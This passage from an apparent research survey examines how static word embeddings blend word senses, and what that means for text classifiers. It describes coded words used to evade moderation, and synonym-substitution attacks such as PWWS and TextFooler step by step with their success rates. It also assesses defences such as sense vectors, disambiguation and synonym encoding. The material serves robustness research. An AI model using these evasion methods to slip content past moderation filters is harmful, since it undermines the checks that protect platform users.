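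Retraining on newer text helps only slowly. On 22 September 2016, "Google" occurred on /pol/ at about five times its normal rate. If all the extra uses were coded, four fifths of that day's uses had the hidden sense. But in a table trained on a year of posts from the board, they would add only four normal days' worth of uses to 365, giving the hidden sense a weight of about 1%. Four days at the same rate would raise it to about 4%. Both figures are far below the share of about 30% at which recognition dropped in the tests by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues. In a general corpus, the share would be far smaller than on the board where the code began.

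A platform could train on recent text from the group itself, as Taylor and colleagues did. The new sense would then have a much larger weight, but the vector would be wrong for everybody else who uses the word. Collecting enough text also takes time, and Firoozfar and colleagues note that users tend to replace code words once these become recognisable. How quickly new code words spread seems to vary. Magu and colleagues found no new terms when they checked the accounts they had identified, and they expected new code words to catch on gradually. But users of /pol/ adopted their code within a day, because one thread had told everyone what to write.

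Automatic searches for new coded terms have had limited success. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) describes an attempt to find emerging dog whistles in social media posts. In a test on artificially prepared data, the method found terms that were not on the researchers' list, including a variation on a known racist phrase that looked like a person's name. In the test closest to real conditions, the best system found no new terms, which the researchers attribute to its cautious threshold. A lower threshold would have let through more ordinary words, and someone would have had to check each one by hand.

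## Synonym attacks that swap one sense for another

Most research on misleading text classifiers uses synonym substitution attacks, which, unlike code words, don't need a group to agree on what words mean. A program replaces words in a text with supposed synonyms until the classifier's label changes. It takes the synonyms from a dictionary or from word vectors. Both mix the senses of ambiguous words, so the program often inserts a synonym for a meaning that the word didn't have in that sentence.

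### The attack step by step

The attacker starts with a text that the classifier labels correctly, and usually needs only to submit texts and read the probability the classifier assigns to each label. The attacker's program first ranks the words by importance, for example by deleting each one and recording how far the probability of the right label falls. For the most important word, it lists candidate replacements, discards those that are the wrong part of speech or change the sentence too much, and tries the rest. If one of them changes the label, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise the program keeps the candidate that lowered the probability most and moves on to the next word.

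Synonym attacks can confuse a word's senses when they list candidate replacements. Chiang and Lee (2022) illustrate this in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* with the film review "I highly recommend it". In WordNet, "recommend" can mean to express a good opinion of something, with the synonym "commend", or to push for something, with the synonyms "urge" and "advocate". Unlike "commend", "urge" changes the review's meaning, but a program that pools the synonyms of every sense treats the two as equally good. Replacing "recommend" with "urge" here is a mismatched-sense substitution, because "urge" is a synonym of a sense that "recommend" doesn't have in this sentence.

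Replacing "great" with "sick" in a concert review keeps the writer's meaning, but the other sense of "sick" misleads the classifier. In the "urge" example, the other sense of the original word misleads the attack program, so readers see a word with a different meaning.

### Pooling the senses in WordNet

The best-known attack that uses WordNet is PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, which Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. For each word $w_i$ in a text $x$ with the right label $y$, the program tries all the word's synonyms, whatever their sense, and keeps the one that most reduces the probability of $y$. Call that reduction $\Delta P_i$. The program also measures the word's saliency,

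$$S_i = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid \hat x_i)$$

where $\hat x_i$ is the text with a marker for an unknown word in place of $w_i$. It then scores each proposed swap by

$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \, \Delta P_i$$

and makes the swaps in descending order of $H_i$ until the label changes. Names get separate treatment: the program can replace a place or person with another of the same type that doesn't occur in texts with the right label.

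This procedure never checks which sense a word has in the sentence. Pooling synonyms from all of a word's senses lengthens the list of candidates, so the most damaging one is more likely to be a word that doesn't fit the sentence.

Ren and colleagues used PWWS to attack convolutional networks (CNNs), which look for patterns in short runs of words, and LSTMs. On IMDB film reviews, the attack cut a CNN's accuracy from 86.6% to 5.5% and an LSTM's from 84.9% to 2.0% while replacing fewer than 4% of the words. It was less effective on news articles with four topic labels, where it replaced 16.8% of the words and cut a word-based CNN's accuracy from 90.6% to 56.7%. Even replacing words with random WordNet synonyms lowered the film-review CNN's accuracy to 45.4%, but this changed 22% of the words.

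In one PWWS example, a reviewer calls a film "funny as hell". PWWS changes "funny" to "laughable", and the LSTM's prediction changes from positive (96.7% confidence) to negative (74.8%). "Laughable" can mean amusing, so it is a synonym by dictionary definition, but people mostly use it for something ridiculous. This is similar to the "sick" case, except that here many readers would probably also take the word as negative.

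### Taking neighbours from static vectors

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020) present TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. Its candidate replacements for a word are up to 50 words with the closest vectors, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The vectors are GloVe vectors adjusted by counter-fitting, which pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. Each word still has only one vector, so the neighbours of an ambiguous word come from several of its senses. Chiang and Lee list 30 such neighbours for "private" in a headline about a private team planning a space flight, including "soldier", from the army rank, and "confidentiality".

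TextFooler keeps only candidate synonyms with the same part of speech as the original word. It then uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that turns a sentence into one vector, to compare the old and new sentences, and drops candidates that lower the similarity too much. If several remaining candidates change the label, it picks the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original.

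The sentence check rejects some nonsensical substitutions but can let a wrong sense through. Jin and colleagues illustrate its value with a review that compares a film to "a south of the border melrose place". The attack replaces "place" with "mise" when the check is off and with "spot" when it is on. They count this as an improvement, but *Melrose Place* is a television series, and "spot" is a synonym for "place" only when "place" means a location.

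### Results for CNN, LSTM and BERT classifiers

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of five collections. The CNN and the LSTM used 200-dimensional GloVe vectors, while BERT represents each word according to its context. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack.

| Texts (%) | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 78.0 → 2.8 | 80.7 → 3.1 | 86.0 → 11.5 |
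| Film reviews, long (IMDB) | 89.2 → 0.0 | 89.8 → 0.3 | 90.9 → 13.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.8 → 1.1 | 96.0 → 2.1 | 97.0 → 6.6 |
| News topics | 91.5 → 1.5 | 91.3 → 3.8 | 94.2 → 12.5 |
| Real or fake news | 96.7 → 15.9 | 94.0 → 16.4 | 97.8 → 19.3 |

BERT kept slightly more of its accuracy on every collection, and the attack had to change more words to fool it, such as 6.1% of the words in an IMDB review against 3.5% for the CNN. Contextual vectors did not make the classifier immune. The gap can't be attributed to BERT's handling of word senses, because BERT is also far larger and had learned from far more text before this training. The table also doesn't measure how much damage static vectors do by blending senses, because all three classifiers take account of neighbouring words in some way and none simply averages word vectors. The attack also keeps searching until it succeeds or runs out of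 words, which pushes every classifier's accuracy towards zero whatever its weakness.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether IMDB reviews altered to fool one classifier would fool the others. The LSTM correctly labelled 84.9% of the reviews that had fooled the CNN, and the CNN correctly labelled 74.9% of those that had fooled the LSTM, although both used the same kind of GloVe vectors. If errors in the vectors had caused most of the wrong labels, we would expect more reviews to fool both. This is only weak evidence against the vectors being the main cause, because each altered review only just fools the classifier it was built against, as in the test of vector length by Chattopadhyay and colleagues.

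### Words whose sentiment depends on the film

An earlier attack used words that can be positive or negative depending on a film's genre. Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, point out that "The movie was hilarious" is praise for a comedy but a complaint about a horror film. A classifier trained on all genres together learns one association for "hilarious", probably a positive one. Adding the word to a negative review of a horror film would then raise the review's score, although a reader would take it as another complaint.

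To find such words automatically, Samanta and Mehta list the words that are much more frequent in one class of reviews than in the other. They make one pair of lists from all the reviews and another pair for each genre. If a review has label $i$ and belongs to genre $k$, the extra candidates are

$$\delta_j \cap \delta_{i,k}, \qquad j \neq i$$

where $\delta_j$ contains the words typical of the opposite label overall, and $\delta_{i,k}$ the words typical of the review's own label within its genre. The program adds these to ordinary synonyms and to typing errors that happen to be real words, such as "god" for "good". It chooses among the candidates with the classifier's gradients, so it needs white-box access, and accepts a genre word as a replacement only if the part of speech matches.

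"Hilarious" has much the same dictionary meaning in both reviews, so strictly speaking this isn't polysemy. A static classifier has the same problem, though, because it has to use one number for two opposite judgements, and a separate vector for each dictionary sense would not solve it. The method may also pick up accidental associations. A word can be typical of positive drama reviews because of one popular film, and inserting it elsewhere would then make no sense to a reader. Samanta and Mehta tested on action films, comedies and dramas, but not on horror films, which they used in their example.

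### How many swaps keep the sense

Chiang and Lee measured how often PWWS picks a synonym of the wrong sense. They examined 26,600 word replacements from 4,140 news texts in which they had fooled a BERT classifier. They used a program to identify the sense of each original word in its sentence, then checked in WordNet how the replacement was related to the original. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms of that sense, while 75.4% were synonyms of a different one. Another 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb.

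One attack changed the headline "Ky. Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" to "Ky. Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". "Yield" is a synonym of "grant" in the sense of conceding something, and "bailiwick" is a synonym of "study" in the sense of a field of knowledge. Later in the same text, the attack replaced the article "A" with "amp", apparently because A is also the symbol for the ampere.

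The result depends on how well the program identified the original senses. Chiang and Lee used NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, but don't name the algorithm or give an error rate. NLTK's built-in function for identifying senses is a version of the Lesk algorithm, which picks the sense whose dictionary definition shares the most words with the sentence. This method is crude, particularly for short news texts that share few words with any definition.

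A tool that often picks the wrong sense could produce a low figure by itself. If it chose senses at random, a good synonym of a word with five senses would match the chosen sense only about a fifth of the time, which is close to the 20.2% reported. When other word forms are left out, matched swaps make up 21.2% of the rest. If the tool finds the right sense with probability $p$, whether or not the swap was a good one, then as a rough bound the true share of matched swaps is at most $0.212/p$. For a tool that is right half the time, that is 42%, so most swaps would still be mismatched. If the tool's accuracy were below about 42%, the figures would no longer show this. The design of PWWS supports Chiang and Lee's conclusion independently of the tool, since nothing in it favours the right sense.

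The count of mismatched swaps may overstate the harm, because WordNet divides meanings finely and some swaps between neighbouring senses do little damage. In "Around the world", PWWS replaced "world" with "cosmos", which Chiang and Lee count as a mismatch between the planet and the universe. The result is odd, but most readers would understand it. An appendix to their paper gives slightly different shares for the same 26,600 swaps, with 16.2% matched, 73.2% mismatched and 6.7% replaced by unrelated words. Chiang and Lee do not explain the difference, but both sets of figures support the same conclusion. When PWWS attacked a CNN, an LSTM and RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, between 15.7% and 16.8% of the swaps matched. The share therefore seems to depend on where the attack gets its synonyms and hardly at all on the classifier.

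### Candidates from vectors and from BERT

Chiang and Lee also checked whether other sources of candidates do better. For each word that TextFooler had changed in a set of news texts, they collected 30 candidates in three ways. The first took the nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted GloVe vectors. The other two used BERT, either to fill in a blank where the word had been or to predict the word again with the original still visible. The table gives the average number of candidates of each type.

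| Source of the 30 words | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, other sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

By this measure, a synonym of the right sense appears in the GloVe list for roughly one word in five at most, and less often in the BERT lists. BERT uses the sentence as context, but it predicts words that fit the gap, and these may not have the same meaning as the original. Some words in the last column are still reasonable substitutes. For "sets" in "Sets Launch Date", BERT proposed "announces", which suits the headline well but isn't a synonym of "set" in WordNet. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate the words in this column.

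The filters for bad candidates are poor at detecting a wrong sense. A minimum cosine similarity between the two words separated synonyms of the right sense from antonyms with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was only 0.63 for separating synonyms of the right sense from those of the wrong sense. A better threshold can't fix this, because the static vectors for "recommend" and "urge" have the same similarity in a film review as in travel advice.

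The Universal Sentence Encoder did no better, on average rating sentences with right-sense and wrong-sense synonyms as equally close to the original. Even with up to ten random common words swapped in, the score stayed above roughly 0.80, and attacks often use a similarity threshold of 0.85 or lower. Chiang and Lee suggest that such encoders rate two sentences as similar when most of their words match, whatever the changed words mean.

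### Has the classifier made a mistake?

If a swap changes what the text says, the classifier may be right to change its label. In an example from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), TextFooler rewrote praise for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" as "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT labelled the new version negative. "Motorbike" is a wrong-sense swap for "ride", but "baffling" and "sappy" make the sentence negative, and a person might well label it that way too.

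Estimates of how common this is differ, partly because the studies asked people different questions. Jin and colleagues had two judges label 100 original film-review sentences and their altered versions, and the labels matched for 92% of the pairs. The judges also rated the similarity of the pairs, which averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues thought that people call two sentences similar whenever only a few words differ, so they asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of the earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues require at least 4, the rating for agreeing that the meaning is the same.

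Both results can be true, because a swap can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. "I highly urge it" is not what the reviewer meant, but it is still clearly a positive review. The peptide article is still recognisable as science or business news despite its headline, because most of the text is intact. If validity only requires readers to give the text its original label, many mismatched-sense swaps pass. Chiang and Lee also require the same meaning, correct grammar and a natural appearance, and they call all mismatched-sense swaps invalid. Their 75.4% is therefore not the share of apparent classifier errors in which the swap had changed the correct label. That share is unknown, because they did not collect human labels for the altered news texts.

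The right standard depends on the purpose. A spammer may not mind clumsy wording as long as customers get the message, and only the label matters for a spam filter. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier misunderstands ordinary English learns little from "bailiwick Peptides", since no ordinary writer would write it. Morris and colleagues accept that some settings need fewer or looser requirements.

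Morris and colleagues also tested the attack under stricter limits. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words to 0.9, from a value they give as 0.5 (Jin and colleagues' paper says 0.7), and the minimum similarity between sentences to 0.98. A grammar checker rejected swaps that introduced errors. The texts' average scores for preserved meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, but the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp and from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews. Most of the fall came from the limit on word similarity. Without it, the success rate on IMDB rose back to 87.1%. Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are relatively robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar.

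That conclusion may be too favourable to the classifiers, because the strict attack tries few real synonyms. Chiang and Lee sorted the 1,227 swaps it made against BERT on news texts. Only 53 (4.3%) were synonyms of the right sense, while 43.2% were other forms of the same word, such as "voted" for "vote". The grammar checker missed many of the wrong verb forms.

An attack on a static classifier is likely to miss words whose rarer sense would fit if it takes its candidates from static vectors. These are the words that blending makes useful to an attacker. The vector for "sick", for example, mostly reflects illness, so it is unlikely to be among the nearest neighbours of "great", and a similarity limit of 0.9 would exclude it in any case. This is an inference from how the vectors work, and none of these studies tested it. WordNet does not have this bias, because it lists rare senses alongside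 common ones. It gives "bully" as an informal synonym of "great", for example, and a sentiment classifier would probably score "bully" as negative. But few readers today would take "a bully concert" as praise.

### Word sense in attacks from 2024 to 2026

Recent attacks have mostly improved other parts of the procedure, for example by reducing the number of queries. *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) uses a variant of TextFooler to build a dictionary of swaps that change the labels of film reviews, and scores them in advance. The attack then applies the highest-scoring swaps to new reviews. It fooled a BERT classifier on 99.7% of IMDB reviews with about 27 queries each, compared with 107 for TextFooler. One swap replaces "brilliant" with "brainy" wherever it occurs, though "brainy" suits a brilliant scientist better than a brilliant film.

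Enhos and colleagues also had five English teachers each label 100 altered texts. On average, the teachers gave 95.6 of them their original label, but they rated the texts' similarity to the originals at only 3.6 out of 5 and often called them clunky or unnatural. As in the earlier studies, the altered texts usually kept their label but lost some of their meaning, though here they all came from a single attack.

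Fixed synonym lists remain common in other attacks. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) takes synonyms from WordNet, as PWWS does. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) gets candidates from a synonym tool and picks the one that most raises the probability of the least likely label, subject to a similarity limit. *Breaking BERT* (2025), which attacks sentiment analysis of tweets, checks part of speech and sentence similarity, and *SEP-Attack* (2026) gives each noun, verb, adjective and adverb its own synonym set. None of these attacks first identifies the sense of the original word, although Chiang and Lee had recommended doing so for attacks that use WordNet.

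Work on protecting classifiers uses the same shortcut. *S-GBT* (2026) aims to certify that no combination of synonym swaps can change a label, and defines a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours in an embedding space. The guarantee would cover replacing "private" with "soldier" if their vectors are close enough, but not replacing a word with a rare-sense synonym whose vector is far away.

Other researchers use the surrounding sentence to choose replacements. *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (2024) hides each target word and lets BERT fill the gap, on the grounds that WordNet's lists and word2vec's vectors ignore context. In Chiang and Lee's test, hiding the word produced the fewest right-sense synonyms, because BERT could no longer see the original word. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025), which is about rewriting text in general, addresses this by giving the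 model both the original sentence and the one with the gap. Human evaluators strongly preferred its replacements to those of other methods. An attack that chose its candidates this way might make fewer sense errors, but a word can fit the sentence well and still change its meaning.

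## Recovering the intended sense while keeping static vectors

Static embeddings give a word the same vector in every context, but a classifier that uses them can still treat "sick beat" and "sick child" differently. A classifier that averages the vectors also ignores context, but others combine the vectors of neighbouring words before scoring, and some systems first try to work out each word's sense. Researchers have mostly tested these methods for accuracy on ordinary text, and hardly ever against a writer who picks ambiguous words on purpose.

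### Classifiers that use neighbouring words

The addition that requires the least computation is fastText's vectors for pairs of adjacent words, such as "sick beat". There are too many possible pairs to store a vector for each, so Joulin and colleagues use a fixed formula to assign each pair to one of 10 million slots, and all pairs in a slot share a vector. A pair that never occurred in training is assigned either to an untrained slot, which adds almost nothing to the score, or to one trained on some unrelated pair. So if the training reviews contain "sick beat" but not "sick bassline", the classifier has no useful evidence about the second phrase beyond its separate words. Longer runs of words carry more context but are less likely to have occurred in training. On one group of review datasets, runs of up to five words worked best.

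Convolutional networks reduce this problem by applying learned weights to the word vectors instead of storing the pairs. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, slides a set of filters along the text. For each window of $h$ words, a filter computes

$$c_i = f(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1} + b)$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1}$ is the vectors of the words in the window laid end to end, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the filter's weights, and $f$ turns negative numbers into zero. The filter's output for the whole text is the largest $c_i$ in any window.

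Suppose a filter spans two words, its weights give 2 for "sick" in first place, 2 for a musical noun in second place and 0 for anything else, and $b$ is −3. "Sick beat" then gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, while "sick child" and "steady beat" each get 2 − 3 = −1, which $f$ turns into 0. Because the filter responds only to the combination, the network can count "sick beat" as strong praise without changing how it treats the phrase "sick child". The vector for "bassline" is probably close to that for "beat", so the filter should also respond to "sick bassline", even if that phrase never occurred in training.

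Kim's network used windows of three, four and five words, with 100 filters for each length, on top of word2vec vectors trained on 100 billion words of Google News. With the vectors frozen, it classified 81.0% of one-sentence film reviews correctly, against 76.1% when the vectors started out random. Adjusting the word2vec vectors during training gave 81.5%, and changed accuracy on Kim's six other datasets by −0.4 to +2.5 points. This adjustment suits the vectors to the task. For example, the nearest neighbour of "bad" changed from "good" to "terrible". It doesn't separate senses, though, because each word still has only one vector.

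The filters miss clues that lie outside their window. For example, no five-word window in "The guitarist came back for an encore and nobody wanted to leave. Sick." contains both "sick" and a word about music. Kim's network passes the filter outputs straight to a linear rule, so it can only add up clues from separate windows, as an averaging classifier does.

A recurrent network can carry a clue further. It reads the words in order and keeps a vector $h_t$ that sums up the text so far:

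$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + V e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the static vector of the current word, and $W$ and $V$ are learned matrices. Because $\tanh$ is nonlinear, the same $e_t$ for "sick" changes the state differently after "guitarist" than after "patient". An LSTM adds gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new word to add. The gates depend on both the current word and the previous state, so the network can learn to add less of the illness part of "sick" after the text mentions a guitarist.

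These networks still have to learn what "sick" means near "guitarist". If the slang sense makes up a tenth of a frozen vector, the vector contains little information about it, and the network has to learn the rest from the labelled reviews. If those reviews don't include the slang, the network can't learn it from them. Using context also doesn't make a classifier secure in general, since TextFooler also defeated a CNN and an LSTM, though partly with word swaps that changed the meaning.

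### A separate vector for each sense

Another approach is to replace the single vector for "sick" with several. Reisinger and Mooney (2010), in *Multi-Prototype Vector-Space Models of Word Meaning*, grouped similar contexts of a word into clusters and built one vector per cluster. The clusters serve as senses, so no dictionary is needed. Huang, Socher and colleagues (2012), in *Improving Word Representations via Global Context and Multiple Word Prototypes*, used the wider document as well as the nearby words. Their method clusters a word's contexts, replaces each occurrence of the word with a numbered version for its cluster, and trains vectors on the relabelled corpus. This took a week for 6,000 words out of a vocabulary of 100,000.

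Neelakantan, Shankar and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space*, merged the two steps. Their version of skip-gram keeps a general vector for each word, plus three sense vectors, each with a cluster centre $\mu(w,k)$. When training reaches an occurrence of $w$, it averages the general vectors of up to five words on either side and picks the sense whose centre is closest to that average:

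$$s = \arg\max_{k} \; \cos\big(\mu(w,k),\, v_{\text{context}}\big)$$

It then updates only the vector of that sense and moves the cluster centre slightly towards the new context. A variant doesn't fix the number of senses in advance, but adds a new one when a context differs enough from all the existing clusters. With 300 dimensions and a corpus of nearly a billion words, the three-sense version trained in 6 hours on one machine, and ordinary skip-gram took 1.5 hours.

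The results for "fox" show what the splitting recovers. In ordinary skip-gram, its five nearest neighbours were all American television channels or stations. The three-sense version produced one vector near "beaver" and "wolf", one near "nbc" and "espn", and one near names such as "dexter" and "kelly". Neelakantan and colleagues argue that blending also distorts the rest of the space. Distances obey the triangle inequality,

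$$d(\text{pollen}, \text{refinery}) \le d(\text{pollen}, \text{plant}) + d(\text{plant}, \text{refinery})$$

so a single vector for "plant" that is close to both "pollen" and "refinery" forces those two words closer together than their meanings warrant.

Clustering can miss deliberately coded uses of a word. A rare sense may not get its own cluster, particularly when the number of clusters is fixed at three. A coded meaning that appears after training has no vector, so the system has to assign every coded "skype" to one of the old senses. Sparse coding, which extracts senses from finished vectors, also cannot represent new meanings, though Khodak and colleagues cite evidence that it finds existing senses much better than clustering does.

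A classifier that uses a table with several rows per word also needs a way to choose the right row. As the survey *From Word to Sense Embeddings* (2018) points out, applications generally need an extra step to identify the sense of each occurrence, and mistakes in that step carry over to the label. Li and Jurafsky's method for learning sense vectors favours common senses. It scores each existing sense by multiplying the number of occurrences already assigned to it by how well it fits the context. If "sick" has 900 occurrences in one sense and 100 in the other, the rarer sense has to fit the context more than nine times as well to become the likelier choice. Favouring common senses is sensible for ordinary text, but an attacker deliberately uses the rare sense.

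In Li and Jurafsky's experiments, sense vectors made no difference on film reviews and very little on a second sentiment dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Accuracy on the Treebank was 81.8% with ordinary 50-dimensional vectors and 82.0% with sense vectors of the same size, a difference that could easily be chance. Ordinary 300-dimensional vectors reached 85.4%, so longer vectors were a simpler way to gain accuracy, though they need more computation.

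Another of their tests suggests that separate sense vectors are less necessary when the network can use context. The task was to predict human ratings of how related two sentences are. In a plain recurrent network, sense vectors raised the correlation with those ratings from 0.824 to 0.836. In an LSTM, they raised it only from 0.843 to 0.846, which was not statistically significant. Li and Jurafsky suggest that the LSTM's gates already filter out the irrelevant parts of a blended vector. That is plausible for text where the context makes the sense clear, but they didn't examine the inside of the network to check.

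### Identifying the sense before classification

Word sense disambiguation (WSD) can also run as a separate program that replaces each word with a labelled sense from a dictionary. The program Pilehvar and colleagues used in their experiments relies on a network that links related senses from WordNet and Wikipedia. For each text, it collects every possible sense of every word and counts the links between them. It accepts the sense with the most links, discards the other senses of that word, and repeats.

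In "Oasis was a rock band formed in Manchester", the sense of "Oasis" with the most links is the band, which is linked to three other senses in the sentence. Accepting it removes the desert sense and its link to "rock" as stone. The program stops when no remaining sense has enough links, and leaves any unresolved words unchanged.

Pilehvar and colleagues fed the result into a classifier with convolutional filters and an LSTM layer. They tried precise senses and 44 broad categories called supersenses, such as animal or event. The table gives accuracy on three topic datasets, including Ohsumed, a set of medical abstracts with 23 labels.

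| Accuracy (%) | BBC news | Newsgroups | Ohsumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting vectors, words | 93.0 | 87.7 | 30.1 |
| Random starting vectors, WordNet senses | 93.5 | 88.1 | 27.2 |
| Random starting vectors, WordNet supersenses | 93.6 | 90.1 | 31.8 |
| Pretrained vectors, words | 97.6 | 91.1 | 29.4 |
| Pretrained vectors, WordNet senses | 97.3 | 90.2 | 30.2 |
| Pretrained vectors, WordNet supersenses | 96.8 | 89.6 | 29.5 |

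Whether senses improve classification therefore depends on the starting vectors and the dataset, although the paper's abstract calls the improvement "consistent". Supersenses helped on all three datasets when the vectors started out random. With pretrained vectors, which a practical system would normally use, plain words did better on both news collections, but senses helped on the medical abstracts, where Wikipedia senses gave the best result of all, 32.4%. On short film-review snippets with pretrained vectors, every version with senses scored below plain words (78.3% to 79.5%, against 80.2%).

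Like Li and Jurafsky, Pilehvar and colleagues partly attribute the sentiment results to the rarity of words whose senses differ in sentiment. A 20-word snippet also gives the program few links to count, and splitting a word into senses divides its training examples among them, leaving fewer for each.

Their pretrained sense vectors may not have been cleanly separated either. Each one starts as the average of the word's ordinary blended vector and a vector built from words that characterise the sense. If the blended vector for "sick" scores −1.6 for sentiment and the words for its slang sense average 2, the slang vector starts at about 0.2, nearly neutral. Training can move it only if the labelled texts contain the slang.

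Neither study tested its classifiers against attacks, so their results measure accuracy and not robustness. WSD would probably help against an attacker who relies on a rare sense in an otherwise clear text. However, it has the least context to work with in short comments, where a single ambiguous word distorts the average vector most. The attacker can also choose surrounding words that mislead WSD. For example, a review that praises a "sick" gig at a club called the Infirmary could steer it toward the illness sense, though no reader would take that link seriously. When the program is unsure, it keeps the plain word, and the classifier uses the blended vector again. WSD helps even less with code words, because it can't select a hidden meaning that its dictionary lacks.

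### One code for all synonyms

A defence can try to make the classifier insensitive to synonym swaps without identifying each word's sense. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) replaces every word with a code it shares with its synonyms. If "film" and "movie" share a code, swapping one for the other leaves the input unchanged.

The encoder works through the vocabulary from the most common word to the rarest. For each word that has no code yet, it finds up to ten neighbours within a set distance in counter-fitted GloVe vectors, the kind TextFooler also uses. If any neighbours already have codes, the word takes the code of the closest of them. Otherwise the word becomes its own code. The encoder then gives the word's code to any neighbours without one. Training and classification both use the codes instead of the original words.

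Wang and colleagues compared normal training with synonym codes, with and without a PWWS attack. The figures below are for IMDB film reviews, and the attack targeted 200 reviews per classifier.

| Accuracy (%) | Normal, no attack | Codes, no attack | Normal, attacked | Codes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88.7 | 86.8 | 4.4 | 71.1 |
| LSTM | 87.3 | 86.8 | 2.2 | 77.3 |
| BERT | 92.3 | 89.5 | 40.7 | 89.3 |

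This is a large gain for a loss of at most 2.8 points on unaltered reviews. Adding altered texts to the training data raised the CNN's accuracy under the same attack to only 5.3%. The test favours the codes, however, because Wang and colleagues built the synonym sets for all methods from the same adjusted GloVe vectors. The attacks therefore drew their swaps from the same kind of neighbourhood that the encoder merges. Synonyms from a slang dictionary would often fall outside that neighbourhood.

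An ambiguous word has different synonyms in each sense. *Synonymy = Translational Equivalence* (2020) calls two words near-synonyms if they share at least one sense and absolute synonyms if they share all of them. A single code per word is exactly right only for absolute synonyms. "Sick" is a near-synonym of "ill" and, in slang, of "awesome", but "ill" and "awesome" are not synonyms of each other. *A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis* (2026) states more generally that synonymy is not transitive if one ignores context.

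How the encoder treats such a word depends on its neighbours. The vector for "sick" mostly reflects illness, so the word would probably share a code with "ill". Replacing "great" with "sick" in a concert review would then still change the code, so the defence would not cover the swap. The error could also grow. If the code for "ill" scores −2, "sick" would score −2 in every sentence instead of −1.6, putting it 4 points below its slang meaning rather than 3.6. Three replacements would still flip the label in the earlier concert review.

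A word with more evenly balanced senses could cause a different error. If it is more common than its synonyms and has neighbours from both senses within the set distance, the encoder may give its code to both groups. The classifier then can't distinguish between words that have nothing in common except one ambiguous neighbour. If this happened with "sick", "the singer was ill" and "the singer was awesome" would produce the same input. The limits on distance and on the number of neighbours make this less likely but don't rule it out.

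Wang and colleagues acknowledge that words in one cluster might not be synonyms in every context. To test whether this matters, they replaced a random 10% of the words in news articles with arbitrary dictionary words. A normally trained CNN lost only 2.4 points of accuracy, and they conclude that the concern is not significant. But random replacements mostly hit words that the topic doesn't depend on, whereas an attacker picks the few that matter. The classifier they tested also didn't use synonym codes. There seems to be no published test of synonym codes on ambiguous words specifically.

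Researchers who group names by meaning have met the same problem. *Unsupervised Methods for Determining Object and Relation Synonyms on the Web* (2014) gives the example of "President Roosevelt", which can mean Franklin or Theodore. If each name can belong to only one group, the grouping can't represent both meanings. Soft clustering can, because it lets a name belong to several groups. But a classifier that used it would have to decide which group applies in a given text, and the codes were supposed to avoid that WSD problem.

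### Passing ambiguous texts to a larger model

An operator can also keep the fast filter for most texts and send only the difficult ones to a contextual model, which reads the whole sentence. At the speeds Yılmaz and colleagues measured, fastText would process a million web pages in about two minutes, and running BERT on 5% of them would take about nine minutes more.

How much computation the filter saves depends on which texts it forwards to the larger model. Forwarding every text that contains a listed word, whatever its score, works better than forwarding only texts that score near the threshold. Blending a word's senses into one vector often produces errors with scores far from the threshold. For example, a coded message in otherwise neutral words can score well inside the harmless range. The list should include only words whose senses suggest different labels. Most common words have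 several senses, so listing them all would send nearly everything to the larger model.

Published error rates for such a two-stage arrangement are hard to find, so they have to be estimated from separate measurements. In tests by Firoozfar and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with a list of disguises recognised 71% of the posts that gave an ordinary word a new meaning, and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary posts. If the first stage forwarded 80% of these coded posts, the two stages together would catch about 57% of them. False alarms would be a bigger problem. If one in a hundred forwarded posts were coded, the model would correctly flag 71 of every 10,000 forwarded posts and wrongly flag 990, so only about one flag in 15 would be right. A person would have to check the flags, or the model would have to be far more accurate than in those tests.

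An attacker can also target the first stage. Posts that use a code word not yet on the list never reach the larger model, so a new code word works until the operator notices it. An attacker could also fill harmless posts with listed words, which takes almost no effort and makes the operator spend computing time running the larger model on all of them.

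## What contextual embeddings change

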